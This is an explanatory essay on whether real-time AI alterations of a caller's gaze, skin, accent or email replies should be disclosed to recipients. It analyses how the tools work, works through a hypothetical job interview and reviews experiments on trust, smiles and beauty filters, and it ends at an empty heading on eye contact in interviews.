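# Should AI tools disclose when they alter a user's own face, gaze, voice or replies in real time?

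## What is altered, and who is affected

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which software modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf. The term covers both spelling correction in email and software that changes a person's eyes, skin or accent during a live call. Zoom, Google Meet and Microsoft Teams now include skin improvement, gaze correction and avatars that resemble the speaker (Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch, *Through the Looking-Glass*, 2026). The person at the other end is usually not told about these features. Whether that person should be told, by whom and in what form, is a practical question for the companies that make the tools, the employers that supply them, the people who use them and the legislators who regulate them.

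Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020) gives the standard definition of the term: mediated communication between people in which a "computational agent" changes or produces messages on behalf of one of them to achieve a communicative or interpersonal goal. Older research on email and video calls had assumed that people produced the messages that the technology carried. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's research summary, also titled *AI-Mediated Communication*, similarly distinguishes the telegram and telephone, which transmitted what people said, from current software that alters the content itself.

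The definition excludes conversations with Siri or Alexa, because the assistant does not represent another person. It also excludes the ranking of posts in a news feed, which affects what people see of each other but does not change the messages.

What remains is still very mixed, so Hancock and colleagues sort it along several dimensions:

- Magnitude is how much the software changes, from one corrected spelling to an entire message.
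- Media type is the medium in which it works: text, audio or video.
- Synchronicity is whether the change happens during a live exchange or before the message goes out.
- The optimisation goal is the impression the software aims at, such as attractive, trustworthy, funny or dominant.
- Autonomy is how far the software acts without the sender's supervision. Picking one of three suggested replies leaves the sender in charge; a program that chats on the sender's behalf mostly does not.
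- Role orientation is whose side the software is on. Most tools work for the sender, but some work for the recipient, for instance by trying to detect emotion or lies in the sender's speech.

These dimensions describe a tool but don't rank it by seriousness. Gaze correction is low in magnitude because it changes a very small part of the picture. Yet an interviewer may care more about where a candidate was looking than about a replaced background that fills most of the screen.

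### Four kinds of alteration

Gaze correction redraws the eyes in live video so that the sender appears to look at the recipient. It compensates for the camera's position above or beside the screen, which makes anyone looking at the other person's face seem to look slightly away. *The shortcomings of video conferencing technology, methods for revealing them* (2025), a review of the field, reports that few common systems convey gaze well. It also describes an experimental system that did, and whose users came to trust each other faster than users of ordinary video calls. FaceTime on the iPhone includes gaze correction, which Apple called "Attention Correction" when testing it in 2019 (Fortune, 2019), reflecting how people take a steady gaze as a sign of attention.

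Some eye-contact tools do more than correct for the camera angle. Microsoft advertises a "teleprompter" setting that maintains eye contact with the audience while the speaker reads from a script. A speaker reading this way is not looking at the audience's faces at all. NVIDIA's Broadcast program has a similar effect, to which the company has added "subtle random eye movements" to make the result look more natural.

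Live retouching changes skin, lighting or facial shape to improve the sender's appearance. Google (2023) brought it to Meet on phones and suggested it for people who had just come from the gym, were getting over a cold or had jet lag. The software smooths the complexion, lightens the area under the eyes and whitens the eyes. Google (2025) later added twelve AI makeup looks, which stay in place while the wearer drinks coffee.

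Accent conversion is the most visible form of voice alteration on the market. It changes a speaker's pronunciation in real time while keeping the words and, as far as possible, the speaker's own voice. Users of the meeting software Krisp select it as their microphone in Zoom or Teams, and everyone else on the call hears the converted speech. The first test version turned Indian accents into standard English, according to heise online's *Accent-free meetings*. Other software can make a speaker sound calmer or more authoritative. Expression filters strengthen, weaken or change an emotion in the face or voice as it is transmitted.

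In March 2026 Krisp released a version of its accent conversion that runs on the listener's device. According to SiliconANGLE's *Krisp launches listener-side, real-time accent conversion* (2026), only the listener hears the adapted speech and can switch it on or off. The result may sound much the same as with the older product, but the person who hears the alteration is now the one who chose it. This difference in role orientation changes who would need to be told.

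Composed replies are messages written by an assistant and sent in the user's name. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* gives an example in which an aunt emails to ask whether she should bring cake instead of pie to a family gathering, and Gmail drafts an answer in the user's tone and style. Google told Fortune (2026) that the software learns that style from past emails, including the user's typical greetings and sign-offs. The user can edit the draft or send it unchanged with two taps, one on the suggestion and one on "Send".

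### Why recipients read these signals as evidence

People cannot see directly whether someone else is paying attention, feels well or means what they say, so they infer it. On a video call, they use facial expression, gaze direction and the timing of answers to reduce their uncertainty about the other person's attitudes and intentions, according to earlier research summarised by Navajas Fernández and colleagues. Glitches in a call can also affect hiring decisions after virtual interviews, even though they have nothing to do with the candidate, according to research in *Nature* summarised in Nature Asia's *Glitchy video calls break down more than just conversation* (2025).

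Each of the alterations above affects an inference of this kind. Gaze suggests attention. According to *Signals, cues and meaning* (Donath, 2011), a smile suggests happiness, smooth skin suggests youth, and an accent suggests country of origin and social class. A written reply suggests that someone thought of the recipient and made the effort to write. Hancock and colleagues raise the case of automated birthday wishes and ask whether an expression of affection or gratitude keeps its value once the recipient knows that software had a part in it.

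Donath distinguishes between two kinds of cues from which people draw conclusions. She reserves the word "signal" for cues meant to communicate, like a wedding ring or a résumé, and calls those that give information away unintentionally "evidence". Wrinkled hands are usually evidence of age. The same feature can be both, as when an applicant writes a résumé to signal suitability and the employer sees in it evidence of the opposite. The ordinary phrase "nonverbal signal" covers both kinds, since it means anything a recipient draws conclusions from besides the words. Much of what live software alters was evidence before it was a signal. Tired eyes, for example, were not meant to communicate anything, but once the sender can choose whether they appear, their absence becomes closer to a deliberate statement.

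Signalling theory, which biologists and economists developed separately in the 1970s, explains why people should put more trust in what a sender cannot easily control. A signal generally stays reliable if producing it truthfully benefits the sender and faking it would take more effort or resources than it is worth. One of the theory's founding papers, by the economist Michael Spence, modelled how a job candidate's level of education could signal quality to an employer. In an earlier article, *Signals in Social Supernets* (2007), Donath gives two extremes, lifting a 500-pound weight and stating an age in an online profile. Lifting the weight is a reliable signal of strength because a weaker person cannot do it. Typing 24 is as easy as typing 62, so only laws and social pressure keep stated ages honest.

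Not all honest signals require waste or sacrifice, as Cronk points out in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*. An accent, for example, takes no effort to produce, but most people cannot change theirs at will, so listeners treat it as good evidence of where a speaker grew up. Eye contact is easier to control than an accent, but holding it for forty minutes while also reading from notes is close to impossible without help.

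Software removes this difficulty, as earlier inventions have. Donath notes that once a tan became a sign of status, people invented tanning beds and spray-on colour. In general, she expects such signals to lose their meaning gradually. Once a signal becomes too unreliable, recipients ignore it, and honest senders lose too because nobody believes them either. However, Hancock and colleagues recall that readers kept blaming writers for spelling mistakes after spellcheckers arrived, so recipients may instead keep crediting the sender with whatever comes through.

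The signals people rely on are not always good evidence. Meta-analyses have found nonverbal cues to lying weak and inconsistent, and people distinguish lies from truth only a little better than chance, about 54% of the time, in the research that Navajas Fernández and colleagues review. An alteration can therefore mislead someone about something the unaltered picture would not have reliably shown.

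### Alteration is not impersonation

Public worry about synthetic video centres on impersonation. *How to Build Digital Humans* (2026), a survey of the technology behind lifelike avatars, gives the warning example of a Hong Kong case in which fraudsters used a deepfake video call to pose as a senior executive and get large money transfers authorised.

People who use gaze correction, retouching, accent conversion or composed replies are still who they claim to be, and they use their own accounts. On a video call the words are also their own, and the tools change only how they look or sound. These alterations are harder to judge than fraud like the Hong Kong call, which almost everyone condemns, because they also resemble flattering lighting, which almost nobody objects to.

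The distinction is not always clear. When software answers messages with little or no supervision, the replies carry the user's real name, but the user may never have read them. Other alterations are obvious to the recipient. When a filter made a lawyer look like a kitten at a virtual court hearing in Texas in 2021, the court knew it was seeing a filter.

### The parties

The simplest case involves a sender, whose face, gaze, voice or reply the software alters, and a recipient, who sees, hears or reads the altered version. In *My AI must have been broken*, a talk on this field of research, Naaman says the difficulty is that the sender gets more efficient communication while the recipient gets less reliable signals.

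The tool maker is a third party, and it makes some of the important choices before any call begins. Google ships its makeup looks switched off, so a sender who wears them has chosen to. Apple shipped FaceTime's eye contact feature switched on, according to Wccftech's *Enable / Disable Eye Contact Feature in FaceTime for iPhone*, so a sender can use it without choosing to, and could then hardly tell the recipient about it. The maker also controls whether the recipient's screen can show a notice.

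Sometimes an employer is also involved. Krisp sells call centres a tool that converts the accents of agents in India, the Philippines, Pakistan and elsewhere into British English. It requires no enrolment and no change to existing workflows. If the company switches the tool on, the agent may have had little say, and the customer hears an alteration that the agent did not ask for.

These alterations can also affect other senders outside the conversation. If many job applicants use AI to correct their gaze, those who do not may look distracted by comparison.

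### A video job interview

In a hypothetical case, one job applicant uses all four kinds of alteration. The applicant has a video interview for a job that includes regular calls with customers. Their identity and qualifications are genuine, and every spoken answer is their own. During the call, gaze correction makes the applicant appear to look at the camera, even when they glance at notes beside the screen. Retouching hides the signs of a cold, and accent conversion changes their pronunciation. That evening, an email assistant writes a thank-you note in the applicant's usual style, which the applicant reads once and sends unchanged.

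The applicant chose all four tools. The interviewer uses none, has not asked about any, and hears nothing about them.

| Tool | What it changes | What the interviewer may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze correction | Where the eyes seem to point | Attention, and answers given without notes |
| Live retouching | Skin and the area around the eyes | Health and rest |
| Accent conversion | Pronunciation, but not the words | Origin, and how easily customers will understand the applicant |
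| Email assistant | The whole text of the note | Effort, interest in the job, skill in writing |

Should the applicant have said something? Two easy cases mark out the range. Hancock and colleagues think it would be absurd to make every auto-corrected message declare the fact, while a label on a machine translation helps the reader to blame odd phrasing on the software instead of the writer. The interview lies somewhere between them, and a decision about it depends on several questions, best taken in this order:

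1. What does each tool actually change, and does it repair a fault of the equipment or show something that did not happen?
2. What does the change do to the interviewer's trust and judgement, as far as anyone has measured it?
3. Does it deceive, given that no spoken answer was false?
4. What does the applicant owe the interviewer, and whose consent counts?
5. Does the answer differ when an employer requires the converted accent, or when software has written the words themselves?
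6. What does the law already require, and of whom?
7. If the interviewer should know, what should the notice look like, who should give it, and how can a tool maker test that people notice and understand it?

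## Establishing what the tool changes

Software that alters a live call takes each video frame or short stretch of sound from the sender's camera or microphone and changes it before passing it to the other party. At 30 frames a second, it has about 33 milliseconds for each frame. Depending on the change, the applicant in the interview example is either correcting an equipment fault or showing the interviewer something that did not happen, and a single tool can do both in the same call.

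### How gaze correction works

NVIDIA has published the steps behind its eye contact feature, which is also in its Broadcast program for consumers:

1. The software finds the face and marks its landmarks, which are points such as the corners of the eyes. From these it works out which way the head is facing.
2. It turns and scales the face to a standard position and cuts out a strip around the eyes, 256 pixels wide and 64 high.
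3. One half of a neural network, the encoder, estimates the angle of the gaze. It also describes the lighting, skin colour, eye shape and any glasses, and keeps these separate from the gaze.
4. The other half, the decoder, draws the eyes again with the gaze pointing forward and everything else as it was.
5. The software reverses the turning and scaling and blends the new strip into the original picture.

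On NVIDIA's graphics chips all this takes less than 5 milliseconds per picture, so no delay gives the correction away.

An older system from Intel moved existing pixels instead of generating new ones. In *Eye Contact Correction using Deep Neural Networks*, Isikdogan, Gerasimow and Michael (2019) trained a network to predict how far to shift each pixel around the eye and how much to brighten the white of the eye. They avoided a network that generates pixels freely because it might invent details such as eyelashes. NVIDIA's decoder does generate the eye region, and the company names eye colour as one of the hardest things to preserve. Both systems change where the sender appears to be looking, but Intel's took every visible detail from the camera image.

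Gaze correction works only within a certain range, because eyes that face forward look wrong in a head turned well to the side. According to NVIDIA's *Advanced Usage*, the developer version by default corrects the gaze fully until the eyes point 20 degrees to the side or 25 degrees up or down. Beyond that, it gradually lets the real gaze through, and it stops correcting at 30 degrees. The correction also starts to fade when the head turns 25 degrees or tilts 20, and it ends when the head turns 30 degrees or tilts 25.

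If gaze correction stopped suddenly, the irises would jump, so NVIDIA's software moves them back at about the speed of a natural eye movement. Isikdogan and colleagues tested their own controls on 100 people and chose a setting at which most did not notice the correction switching on or off but still felt they had eye contact. The smoother transition makes calls more comfortable, but it also removes the one visible flaw that might have led a recipient to guess the software was running.

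### How far off the camera is

In the interview example, suppose that the applicant sits 60 cm from a laptop and that the lens is 10 cm above the interviewer's face on the screen. The angle between looking at the lens and looking at the face is then

arctan(10 ÷ 60) ≈ 9.5 degrees.

When the applicant looks at the interviewer's eyes on the screen, the interviewer sees a gaze that is 9.5 degrees too low. Sitting one metre from the screen reduces the angle to 5.7 degrees. Using a phone helps only a little, because the face on the screen is closer to the lens but also closer to the user. With the lens 5 cm above the other person's face and the phone 35 cm away, the angle is still about 8 degrees.

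Whether the interviewer would notice depends on how precisely people perceive eye contact, which varies with the direction of the gaze. Chen (2002), in *Leveraging the Asymmetric Sensitivity of Eye Contact for Videoconferencing*, found people roughly ten times less sensitive to a gaze that falls below their eyes than to one that falls left, right or above. Chen suggests that people tend to assume eye contact unless they are sure there is none. Anatomy may also contribute, because the upper eyelid follows the eye down and keeps the iris in much the same position within the visible white, whereas the lower lid stays still when the eye looks up.

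Estimates vary of how far below a camera people can look and still appear to make eye contact. Gao, Jayakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Look at the Camera*, summarise experiments from around 1970 in which viewers lost the sense of eye contact at about 5.5 degrees below the camera. They put the highest earlier estimates at about 7 degrees. For their own experiment, they photographed four people looking at marks above and below a webcam, using an eye tracker to check that each person's gaze was within half a degree of the mark. Seventeen viewers judged the 88 photographs from 60 cm away. The viewers reported eye contact most often when the person had looked about 2 degrees below the lens, and more often than chance only down to about 3 degrees.

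At 60 cm, 3 degrees is about 3 cm on the screen, 5.5 degrees is just under 6 cm, and 7 degrees is a little over 7 cm. The applicant's 10 cm is more than all three. People may accept more in conversation than they do in photographs, since Chen's viewers were more forgiving during a live exchange than with a looped video. Even so, an applicant who looked at the interviewer the whole time would probably seem to be looking down. Correcting the applicant's gaze is a repair because it shows the interviewer roughly what they would have seen across a table.

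Gaze correction that aims the user's eyes at the lens itself slightly overcorrects, because people who look straight into a camera seem to be looking a little upward. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest that future gaze correction should aim about 2 degrees lower.

### The same correction hides the notes

Now suppose the applicant's notes are on a stand next to the laptop, level with the lens and 20 cm to its left. Looking at them turns the eyes by arctan(20 ÷ 60), or 18.4 degrees. That is within NVIDIA's 20-degree limit, so if the applicant moves only their eyes, the interviewer sees steady eye contact while the applicant reads. If the notes were 40 cm to the left of the lens, the angle would be 33.7 degrees and the interviewer would see the glance.

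The software measures the direction of the applicant's eyes but has no information about what lies in that direction. It therefore produces the same picture whether the applicant is looking at the interviewer or at the notes, and the interviewer can no longer tell which. Even if the applicant did look at the interviewer for the entire answer, the picture is no longer evidence of it.

Windows lets users choose how strongly it corrects their eye contact. According to Microsoft's *Windows Studio Effects Overview*, the "Standard" setting subtly corrects the gaze of someone looking down from the camera to the screen, but does not adjust left or right movement. A sideways glance at notes would remain visible. The "Teleprompter" setting corrects more aggressively, for someone whose eyes scan the whole screen while reading. Standard is the better choice for an applicant who wants only to compensate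 for the camera's position.

Standard can still hide that a user is reading notes, though. A document open just below the interviewer's picture requires much the same downward look as the picture, so Standard would correct both. A user can also hide notes without software, because a short list taped within 3 cm below the lens falls inside even the strictest measured tolerance.

Some tools add eye movements that the sender didn't make. Constant eye contact can look like staring, so NVIDIA gives developers an option that makes the redrawn eyes look away at random moments. The option is off by default, and when it is on, the eyes move by up to 5 degrees unless the developer changes the limit. The random eye movements in the consumer program serve a similar purpose. Because these glances don't match anything the sender's eyes did, they can't be correcting for the camera angle and serve only to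 make the correction harder to notice.

### Retouching

Retouching starts from the same landmarks, which let the software treat skin, eyes, brows and lips differently. There are three main operations.

Smoothing averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Fine lines and blemishes blend into the skin around them, while the edge of the jaw stays sharp because the colours on either side are too different to be averaged. Relighting brightens the face and softens its shadows, as if there were a lamp behind the camera. Reshaping moves the landmarks, for instance by bringing the two sides of the jaw closer together, and stretches or squeezes the picture in between to fit.

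The retouching features in ordinary meeting programs mostly smooth and brighten the user's face. Google Meet offers its touch-up in two strengths, "Subtle" and the somewhat stronger "Smoothing". Webex's *Touch up your appearance in calls and meetings* describes a similar effect on fine lines, blemishes and uneven skin. Webex says the effect doesn't change facial features or skin tone, and that users look as if they had "a little extra rest".

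Relighting is a separate feature in some products. NVIDIA Broadcast has a "Virtual Key Light" that reduces shadows and lights the face evenly. Microsoft says the "Portrait light" in Windows improves the light on someone in a dim room and removes strong reflections from the screen. Like correcting the camera angle, relighting mostly makes up for the setting, whereas smoothing hides lines and blemishes that are on the sender's face. Lightening under the eyes could do either, since a ceiling lamp and a bad night's sleep leave similar shadows. In the interview example it is closer to smoothing, because the applicant wants to hide a cold.

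Software can go well beyond retouching. Deepfake methods can change features such as skin tone, hair colour, apparent age and apparent gender, according to *Technology-driven Alteration of Nonverbal Cues and its Effects on Negotiation* (Baten and Hoque, 2020). A label such as "touch-up" does not show exactly what a product does, so it is worth checking whether it reshapes the face. Webex says its effect does not. If a maker does not say, a sender can compare the outline of the face with the effect on and off.

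### Expression filters

An expression filter also tracks the face, but it moves the landmarks around the mouth and eyes toward or away from a particular expression, then redraws the face to match. Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues built a video-call platform that does this with smiles and used it in a speed-dating experiment (*Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction*, 2024).

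The filter added or removed a fixed amount of smile, so the altered smile still grew and faded with the real one. A viewer could still see someone react to a joke, for instance, but would misjudge how cheerful that person was overall. A filter that showed the same smile whatever the sender did would hide the reactions as well.

Participants saw the other person's altered face but not their own, and they did not notice the alteration. Each therefore sent an expression they had neither chosen nor seen. In a commercial product, a preview of the outgoing picture would at least let the sender know about the alteration.

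Voice filters can similarly raise or lower the pitch of speech, or shift its formants, the frequency bands that the shape of the mouth and throat strengthens. Spreading the lips in a smile raises the formants, so shifting them upward can make neutral speech sound friendlier. The words, the rhythm and most of the variation in tone still come from the speaker.

It also matters who hears the altered voice. Baten and Hoque describe an experiment by Costa and colleagues in which speakers heard their own voice made calmer while their partner heard the original. The speakers became less anxious, so they may well have behaved differently, but the tool did not alter what their partner heard. With accent converters that run on the speaker's side, the listener hears the altered voice and the speaker hears the original.

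### Accent conversion

Changing an accent takes more than shifting frequencies. In 2020, Baten and Hoque described live accent conversion as something software would soon do, with a call-centre agent speaking naturally while the program changed the accent. Products such as Krisp's now convert accents live.

Accent conversion is hard because the same stream of sound carries the words, the speaker's voice and the pronunciation, and the software is supposed to change only the pronunciation. A typical converter first turns the incoming speech into a sequence of speech sounds, or learned codes that serve the same purpose, and removes as much of the accent as it can. It represents the speaker's voice separately, including its pitch and timbre. A synthesiser then combines the two to produce new speech with the target pronunciation.

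The interviewer therefore hears generated sound, even though the applicant chose and spoke every word. If the first step mistakes one sound for another, the interviewer may hear a different word from the one the applicant said, such as "fifty" instead of "fifteen" in an answer about salary. Rhythm, hesitation and emphasis may also be lost, depending on how much of the original timing the converter keeps. The applicant can't easily check any of this during the call, because callers don't normally hear their own outgoing voice.

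Delay is the other constraint. How a speaker pronounces a sound often depends on the sound that follows, so the converter has to wait for a little more speech before producing anything. Waiting for 200 milliseconds of further sound adds at least that much delay, however fast the computer is. Telephone engineers generally try to keep the total one-way delay below about 150 milliseconds, and at several hundred milliseconds people start talking over each other. A shorter wait makes mistakes more likely.

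An accent converter makes every reply a little slower, and an interviewer may mistake the delay for hesitation. A maker describing what its product changes should therefore state the added delay as well as the accents it supports.

### Who switches it on, and for which calls

FaceTime's eye contact correction is on by default and easy to miss. AppleInsider tested it and found the effect so subtle that few people would have bothered to turn it on, but noted that anyone who had made a FaceTime video call since upgrading to iOS 14 had already used it. However, iDownloadBlog's *How to disable FaceTime eye contact correction on iPhone* reports that the correction sometimes bends lines that run across the eyes and nose, most visibly on people who wear glasses. The switch is in the phone's FaceTime settings, where nobody would come across it during a call.

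Retouching is usually off by default, and Webex sets it to 50 percent strength when a user turns it on. But the setting can carry over to later calls. Google Meet keeps the chosen makeup for the next meeting, and Zoom's mobile app does the same with its retouching, according to instructions from Illinois State University. Someone who turned on retouching months ago may have forgotten about it.

Windows applies its effects at the level of the camera, so once a user turns one on, it works by default in any program that uses the camera in the standard way, even one not designed for it. Microsoft's *What is Windows Studio Effects?* gives Teams and Zoom as examples and presents this as a convenience because users don't have to set up each program separately. The effects require a computer with a suitable AI chip, and the Teleprompter setting is available only on some of the more powerful ones.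 A job applicant with such a computer could turn on the eye contact effect for a call with relatives and still have it on in an interview on a different program, without changing any settings.

The same design makes disclosure easier, because Microsoft lets any program on the computer check which effects the camera supports and turn them on or off. A meeting program on the applicant's side could detect that the eye contact effect is on and send that information to the interviewer. The interviewer's computer can't check for itself, because it receives only the finished video.

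Software sometimes changes a caller's appearance without anyone intending it to. Baten and Hoque describe an NVIDIA method that saves data on slow connections by sending one full picture of the caller, followed only by the positions of points around the eyes, nose and mouth. The recipient's computer uses these to reconstruct the moving face, and any error in the reconstruction changes the expression the recipient sees. Anyone deciding about disclosure should therefore ask what the software does to the signal, whatever its purpose.

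### An inventory for any tool

Six questions are enough to describe a tool for the decisions that follow.

- Which signal does it change? "Video enhancement" is too vague an answer. "The direction of the eyes" will do.
- How large is the change? Degrees, a strength setting or the share of words affected are all better than "subtle". NVIDIA Broadcast can show the original and altered picture side by side, which makes this easy to check.
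- Does the result follow the sender's real state or replace it? To find out, the sender can change the real thing and watch the output. If they look at the notes and the picture stays the same, the tool has replaced their gaze.
- Who controls it? This covers who turned it on, who can turn it off, and whether it started switched on.
- Who can see or hear the alteration? The sender, the recipient, both or neither may be able to compare it with the original.
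- What remains on record? A meeting program that receives only altered video can record only altered video, so nobody can later use its recording to check what the sender really did.

Gaze-correction software has to estimate where a user is looking before it can redirect their gaze, and NVIDIA's version can output the angles along with the picture. Isikdogan and colleagues noted that a video-calling program with their corrector could compile gaze statistics with almost no extra work. The tool that hides an applicant's gaze from an interviewer can therefore also log it. That may not matter much on a personal laptop, but employees who get the tool from their employer should know whether it stores the angles and who can read them.

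The table shows the completed inventory for the interview, assuming gaze correction with NVIDIA's default range, light retouching without reshaping, and the distances used above.

| | Gaze correction | Live retouching | Accent conversion | Thank-you note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal changed | Direction of the eyes | Skin and the area around the eyes | Pronunciation, and slightly the speed of replies | The whole text |
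| Size of change | 9.5 degrees when looking at the interviewer, 18.4 when reading notes | Light smoothing and brightening | Every spoken word | Every sentence |
| Follows or replaces the real state | Replaces the gaze within the range, follows it outside | Follows expression and movement, hides signs of the cold | Keeps the words if it works correctly, replaces the accent | Replaces the applicant's own wording, though the applicant read and accepted it |
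| Who controls it | The applicant | The applicant | The applicant | The applicant, who could have edited the draft |
| Who can compare it with the original | The applicant, in a preview | The applicant, in a preview | Nobody during the call | Nobody, since the applicant wrote no version of their own |
| What remains on record | Altered video if someone records the call; possibly gaze angles | Altered video if someone records the call | Converted speech if someone records the call; possibly the original, if the maker stores it | The sent note; possibly the draft, if the provider stores it |

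Only the gaze column needs two figures for the size of the change. If the applicant puts the notes away, or switches to a correction that doesn't alter sideways movement, the 18.4-degree change disappears and the rest is mostly a repair.

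## Measuring what the alteration does to recipients

Gaze correction may move the applicant's eyes by 9.5 degrees, but whether this changes the interviewer's opinion of the applicant has to be measured separately. Researchers do this by showing people altered and unaltered versions of the same person and comparing their opinions. They have tested retouched faces and altered smiles this way. For eye contact in interviews, the evidence comes from people who actually looked at the camera or away from it.

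### Less trust, but no more suspicion

Navajas Fernández and colleagues came closest to testing ordinary meeting software. They had 2,000 adults in the United States each watch six clips, about 40 seconds long, in which a stranger described someone they knew. Half of the descriptions were made up. The researchers used Microsoft Teams to make three versions of the clips. One was unaltered, one had Teams' skin smoothing, lighting adjustment and a virtual background, and one replaced the speaker with an animated avatar designed to resemble them.

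After each clip, participants said whether the speaker was lying, how confident they were in that judgment and how trustworthy the speaker seemed. Anyone who judged at least five clips correctly earned an extra $2, which doubled their pay.

About half of the participants saw six clips of the same version. The rest saw two clips of each version, as might happen in a meeting where only some people use AI features. The table shows the average trust ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

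| Version | All six clips the same | Versions mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.510 | 0.499 |
| Retouching and virtual background | 0.504 | 0.477 |
| Avatar | 0.485 | 0.419 |

Participants answered on a five-point scale, so one step equals 0.25. When the versions were mixed, ratings fell by less than a tenth of a step for retouched speakers and by about a third of a step for avatars. When all six clips used the same version, ratings fell by about a tenth of a step for avatars, and retouching made no reliable difference.

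Retouching reduced trust by a statistically significant amount in the mixed setting, where other people appeared unretouched, but not in the other setting. When the researchers compared the two settings directly, the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.26), so the data don't show that retouching reduces trust only in the mixed setting. For avatars, the extra loss of trust in the mixed setting was reliable.

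Avatars probably lost more trust when mixed with other clips because they stood out. Participants called them "weird" and "hard to read", and one described people who use them as "social snipers". Fewer participants commented on the retouched clips, and those who did typically mentioned a blurred background, a border around the person or lighting that looked edited. The experiment did not test smoothing separately from the virtual background, so a visible edge around the speaker may have caused some of the small loss of trust. A job applicant who uses retouching without a virtual background might lose less trust, or none.

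Participants who trusted a speaker less did not call that speaker a liar more often. They believed 58% to 62% of the statements, whichever version they saw. They were right 51% to 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Even the avatars, which removed the speaker's real eyes and expressions, made no reliable difference to overall accuracy.

This is fairly good evidence that filters don't make lies much harder to catch, but it can't rule out a small effect. The experiment could detect a change of three to five percentage points but would probably have missed a change of one or two. People who saw unaltered clips beat guessing by only two to four points, so an alteration could have removed half of that advantage without the researchers noticing.

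Confidence fell only when the versions were mixed, from 0.57 for unaltered clips to 0.556 for retouched ones and 0.529 for avatars. Navajas Fernández and colleagues warn that lower confidence may make people hesitate in settings such as remote hiring. However, participants rated themselves somewhat more than "moderately confident" in judgments that were barely better than chance, so slightly lower confidence may have been an improvement.

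The experiment is a limited guide to a real interview. The speakers were strangers in recordings, with little to lose if nobody believed them, and the viewers could not ask follow-up questions. The researchers also did not test gaze correction, since the speakers in the original recordings were already looking into the camera. That gap is important because gaze correction changes a cue that many viewers said they relied on. When asked what had most influenced their judgment of the last clip, 42% of those who saw an unaltered speaker chose gaze and eye contact, compared with 30% who chose facial expressions.

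### Altered smiles in live conversation

Experiments with altered nonverbal signals began in virtual reality, where software already had to redraw each person. Bailenson, Beall and colleagues (2005), in *Transformed Social Interaction, Augmented Gaze, and Social Influence in Immersive Virtual Environments*, had a presenter read a persuasive passage to two listeners. In one condition, called augmented gaze, each listener saw the presenter looking directly and only at them, which no real speaker can do with two people at once. Women agreed with the passage more under augmented gaze than under the other gaze conditions.

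*Let the Avatar Brighten Your Smile* (Oh, Bailenson and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which pairs of strangers talked through avatars that copied their facial expressions. For some pairs, the software made each smile slightly bigger than the real one. Those pairs used more positive words to describe the conversation and felt better after it. More than 90% of participants did not detect the change.

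In their speed-dating study, Arias-Sarah and colleagues later moved the experiment from avatars, which are an obvious alteration even if the extra smile is not, to ordinary video of real faces. Thirty-one single heterosexual people aged 20 to 27 went on 60 unscripted four-minute video dates. On every date, the software raised both partners' smiles, lowered both, or raised one and lowered the other. Participants rated each partner from a photograph before the date and again afterwards, and the researchers analysed how the ratings changed.

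People who saw a raised smile thought their partner was keener to see them again. They were most attracted to their partner when the software had raised both smiles. Their attraction was then more than half a standard deviation higher than on dates where it had raised one smile and lowered the other. Participants also enjoyed the conversation more when the software moved both smiles in the same direction, whether up or down.

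The software changed how participants felt about the conversation, but their answers about how much their partner had smiled did not differ reliably between conditions. The researchers questioned participants in three increasingly direct stages. In the last, they said that some participants had seen altered smiles and asked each person whether they thought they were one of them. The researchers concluded that nobody had consciously noticed. A rule that required recipients to ask about alterations would not have helped these participants, because people can't ask about an alteration they don't suspect.

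The altered smiles also changed how people behaved. Men spoke with higher formants when the filter had increased the smile of the woman they were talking to, much as people do when they smile. In an interview, a friendlier face might put the interviewer at ease, and a relaxed interviewer might draw better answers out of the applicant. If so, a recording would contain real answers that the applicant would not have given without the filter. The experiment did not test this possibility.

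The researchers altered both people's faces on every date, so the findings are hard to apply to one person using an expression filter. They compared raised smiles with lowered smiles, never with natural ones. The experiment provides strong evidence that covert changes to expression can influence a live conversation, but it doesn't measure how much an applicant would gain by making their own face look slightly warmer. The exact effect sizes are also uncertain because the study had only 31 participants.

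### Better-looking faces get credit for other qualities

People tend to assume that someone good-looking is also clever and trustworthy, which psychologists call the attractiveness halo effect. Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) measured how a beauty filter changes this effect in *What is beautiful is still good*. They applied a popular filter to photographs of 462 people and had 2,748 participants rate ten photographs each. No participant saw the same person with and without the filter, and the researchers did not tell participants that half of the photographs were filtered.

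The filter raised the average attractiveness rating from 3.57 to 5.01 on a seven-point scale. It improved the typical rating of 96% of the faces and lowered none. Participants also rated the filtered faces as more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy. The paper's fitted lines imply average gains of about 0.5 points for intelligence and 0.3 points for trustworthiness.

Faces that started with lower ratings gained the most, so the filter also narrowed the differences between people. Attractiveness accounted for about 33% of the variation in perceived intelligence among the original photographs and less than 4% among the filtered ones. Gulati and colleagues therefore suggest that filters might reduce the halo effect. This is an argument for letting applicants use filters, but only if nearly all of them do, because one filtered face among unfiltered rivals still has an unearned advantage.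 Filters also don't remove every bias, since participants rated men as more intelligent than women and the gap was wider after filtering.

Filters raised trust in the photographs, whereas retouching slightly lowered it in the Teams videos. Several differences could explain this. Beauty filters of this kind can change the shape of the eyes, nose, chin and lips, so the alteration was probably much stronger than light smoothing. A still photograph also can't flicker or show a shifting edge when the person moves, and the photographs had no virtual backgrounds. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other in the two experiments, so it is unclear whether the applicant's light retouching would raise, lower or not affect the interviewer's trust.

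Retouching could also harm applicants who don't use it, by making them look worse in comparison. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* with 570 American adults who evaluated candidates for a customer service position. Each participant saw candidates with either ordinary photographs, retouched photographs, or AI-generated faces chosen for their attractiveness. Everyone also rated a shared set of candidates with photographs of real people.

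Participants who had seen the AI-generated faces rated the real candidates as less trustworthy and less hireable, and put fewer of them forward for an interview. Retouched photographs had no such effect. This is evidence against the idea that retouched applicants hurt everyone else's chances, at least where employers judge them from photographs. The worry is still reasonable, because sufficiently attractive artificial faces did hurt other people's chances.

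### Does eye contact matter in an interview?

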